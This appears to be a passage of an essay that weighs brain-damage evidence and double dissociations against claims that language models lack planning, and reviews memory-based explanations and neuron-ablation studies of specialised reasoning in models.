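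Malharin and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a simpler network that had only two sets of connections. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, most of these 100 simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete ones. So the same kind of damage in the same place could produce opposite deficits. However, the researchers counted any difference in the right direction, and many were small. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that apparent double dissociations in another network were just the two tails of a bell curve.

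Plaut gave a similar warning about single-case studies, because equally severe damage can produce different results. A researcher who picks the most striking patient may be reporting an extreme result of ordinary damage. Studies of patients can also miss modules that do exist. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations typically do not reveal a system's real modules.

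Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) argued that evidence from brain damage would continue to constrain theories even if the mind is less neatly divided than psychologists once assumed. For example, any theory of planning has to explain why some patients can describe a sensible plan but don't follow it. But a system could behave this way with or without a planning module.

### Language models as frontal patients

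Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Scaling* that people with prefrontal damage keep their language and knowledge but fail at planning in several steps. They think leading language models have the same problem, with encyclopaedic knowledge but fragile plans. In their view, a language model resembles the back of the brain, which stores knowledge and recognises patterns, and it has nothing like the prefrontal cortex. They argue that more training on text would only enlarge the part that already works, so developers should build a separate executive layer in the software around the model. This layer would break goals into steps, manage memory, choose tools and catch errors.

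Patients with frontal damage differ too much for one simple description to fit them all. The patient EVR could work out sensible plans, patients with frontal pole damage mostly did well on tower puzzles, and many people with right frontal damage also lose fluid intelligence. So a language model can't resemble all of these patients at once.

Tian and colleagues' description of the models is partly out of date. Two of the sources they cite for the weakness date from 2023 and 2024, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved about as many hard planning problems as the best classical planners. The comparison fits plan execution better, since agents still lose track of things on long tasks.

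Tian and colleagues also claim that planning has to come from a separately engineered layer. But GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4.1 in those planning tests without any supporting software. Tian and colleagues could reply that the gain probably came from reinforcement learning, so more training on text alone might not have produced it. That reply would defend their claim about text, but it wouldn't show that developers need to put planning outside the network.

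They acknowledge that their analogy concerns function, not anatomy, and supports only a distinction between knowledge and executive control. This limit is reasonable, but proposing a separate layer is a claim about structure, which a distinction between functions does not establish. The same network could perform both functions or learn the one it lacks.

The advice to work on supporting software might still be good. The ShellBench results showed how much that software can matter, and they support the advice better than findings from neurological patients do.

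Tian and colleagues add that the executive layer should run on the user's own device, partly because each exchange with a distant data centre takes 200 to 500 milliseconds, or 10 to 50 seconds over 50 to 100 actions. That delay is annoying when someone is waiting for an answer to a spoken request, but it hardly matters in a project that takes a week.

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, also suggests that language models plan badly because they lack the control that the prefrontal cortex provides, but he proposes a different remedy. He would train models on recordings of human brain activity as well as text, so that they might learn from the processes behind what people write. If the same diagnosis can support both adding a layer outside the network and training the network on new data, it gives developers little guidance on what to build.

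### A damaged brain and an untrained network

EVR acquired his knowledge and professional skills while he could still run his own life. His high IQ afterwards shows that reasoning can survive the loss of good planning, but not that reasoning could have developed without it. Predicting whether AI systems will become generally intelligent before they can plan requires evidence about how these abilities develop.

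Early brain damage can have very different effects from late damage. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) mention in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that people who had a whole hemisphere removed early in life to treat epilepsy can still develop close to normal cognitive abilities. The effect of losing a brain region therefore depends on whether the brain has time to reorganise.

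A weakness in an AI system may come from its training rather than from missing parts. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a network to form the past tense of English verbs. The intact network got every verb right. A version that started with 80% of its connections missing got 75% of regular verbs right, such as "liked", but only 22% of irregular ones. Another version had all its connections, but its training examples left out the regular ending 60% of the time, to imitate a child who has trouble hearing it. This version got 38% of regular verbs right and 97% of irregular ones.

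The network with incomplete examples needs complete ones, not a module for regular verbs. Similarly, GPT-2 Large could learn the star puzzle once Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answers, so it would have been wrong to conclude from its earlier failure that it lacked a planning system.

There is also no reason to expect the same abilities to be separable in brains and in language models. In people, working memory and inhibition tend to go together. The openly available models that de Langis and colleagues tested remembered digits far better than people do but were much worse at inhibition. So the existence of human patients with a planning deficit doesn't show that AI systems will have one, and AI systems could have one even if no such patient had ever existed.

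### Poor memory as a rival explanation

Park (2026), in *Position*, argues that language models lack memory. Psychologists distinguish *explicit memory*, which stores facts and events that a person can consciously recall, from *implicit memory*, which includes habits and skills such as riding a bicycle. Explicit memory depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that can store an event after one exposure. The hippocampus uses a small, distinct group of neurons for each event, which keeps similar events from getting mixed up. Implicit memory builds up gradually through practice.

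Park thinks language models learn implicitly. Training reduces a model's errors through many small adjustments over huge numbers of examples, much as practice and reward shape a habit. He argues that long-term strategic planning relies heavily on explicit memory and can't arise from this kind of learning alone.

As Park notes, people with hippocampal damage can lose their memory for events but keep their general knowledge and language. They would presumably also have trouble running a long project. A fluent, knowledgeable system that fails at long tasks therefore resembles a patient with amnesia about as much as one with frontal damage, which weakens the comparison with frontal patients.

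Giving an agent a complete and accurate record of what it has done and still has to do can help distinguish poor memory from poor executive control. If poor memory is the problem, the record should help a lot. If the agent still strays from the task despite having the record, the problem is probably executive control. Shallice and Burgess's patients similarly failed to act on instructions they could recall.

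The evidence from AI systems is mixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mistakes on a short Stroop list look like a failure of control, and in Sinha and colleagues' adding task, an ordinary model did worse when given a longer record of its own mistakes. But the models that hardly improved with practice at Earthborne Rangers may have been unable to retain what they had learned.

Park's argument is also mainly about what training does to a network. A running model can use a fact it has read only once, as long as the text is still available, and an agent can save notes in a file. These notes partly serve as explicit memory, but deciding what to write down and remembering to look at it later are executive tasks. Tian and colleagues' executive layer would also manage memory, so if it made agents better at long tasks, that wouldn't show which diagnosis was right.

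### Separate neurons for separate kinds of reasoning

Researchers can damage a language model directly and measure what it loses, so they don't have to rely on analogies with patients. Han and colleagues did this with six openly available models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning, 9 on the physical world and 9 on social situations. They chose these domains because each is thought to depend on a different network in the human brain.

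For each task, they wrote pairs of questions that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how important each neuron is to the task:

$$\text{importance} = (z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times g$$

Here z is the neuron's activity on each version of the question, and g measures how much a small change in that activity would shift the model from one answer to the other. A neuron is important if its activity differs between the versions and affects the answer.

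Han and colleagues compared the 0.1% of neurons most important for each task. The overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks from the same domain and 3.0% between tasks from different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone nearly reproduced the four domains. In GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning weren't separate from each other. This suggests that the division among kinds of reasoning reflects how capable models solve the problems, and not just the different vocabulary of the questions.

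The researchers then carried out *ablations*, which disable part of a network to see what it does. They replaced the activity of the important neurons for one task with their activity on the alternative question, and tested the model on the other tasks:

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
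| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Setting the neurons to zero or to their average activity gave similar results. These double dissociations are much better controlled than those in patients, because the researchers chose the damage and could repeat it in six models. They also make it hard to describe a language model as one undivided store of knowledge, as Tian and colleagues do, because training produced specialised groups of neurons that nobody designed.

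None of the 46 tasks tests planning. The closest are probably predicting the output of short computer programs and working out someone's goal from their behaviour, but neither requires the model to choose a sequence of actions. Han and colleagues assigned formal reasoning to the multiple-demand network, which Duncan thinks also breaks complex activities into steps. If planning works similarly in language models, it might share neurons with formal reasoning instead of having its own. Han and colleagues didn't test this, and they note that many of their tasks haven't been checked against human brain activity.

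Their method might also miss executive processes. Suppose some neurons track what the model is supposed to be doing. They would probably be equally active for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so the difference in the formula would be zero and the method would count them as unimportant, even if the model couldn't answer either question without them. The method could therefore miss a process that all 46 tasks need.

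The experiments on rhymes and chess come closer to testing planning, but they mostly interfered with particular plans. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed one planned rhyme, Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared another, so it could still plan. Cutting one connection in Leela's network did impair its ability to look ahead in some puzzles. But that network only plays chess, so the experiment can't show whether a model could lose planning and keep its language and general knowledge.

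To test whether planning is separate from other abilities in a language model, researchers could look for neurons that matter when two problems require different plans, disable them, and test the model on planning, knowledge and other reasoning. Small errors add up over a long plan, so disabling neurons that made the model slightly less reliable at everything could look like the loss of a planning system. Using planning tasks with few steps would help rule this out, as would finding other neurons whose loss made the model worse at other reasoning but left it able to plan.
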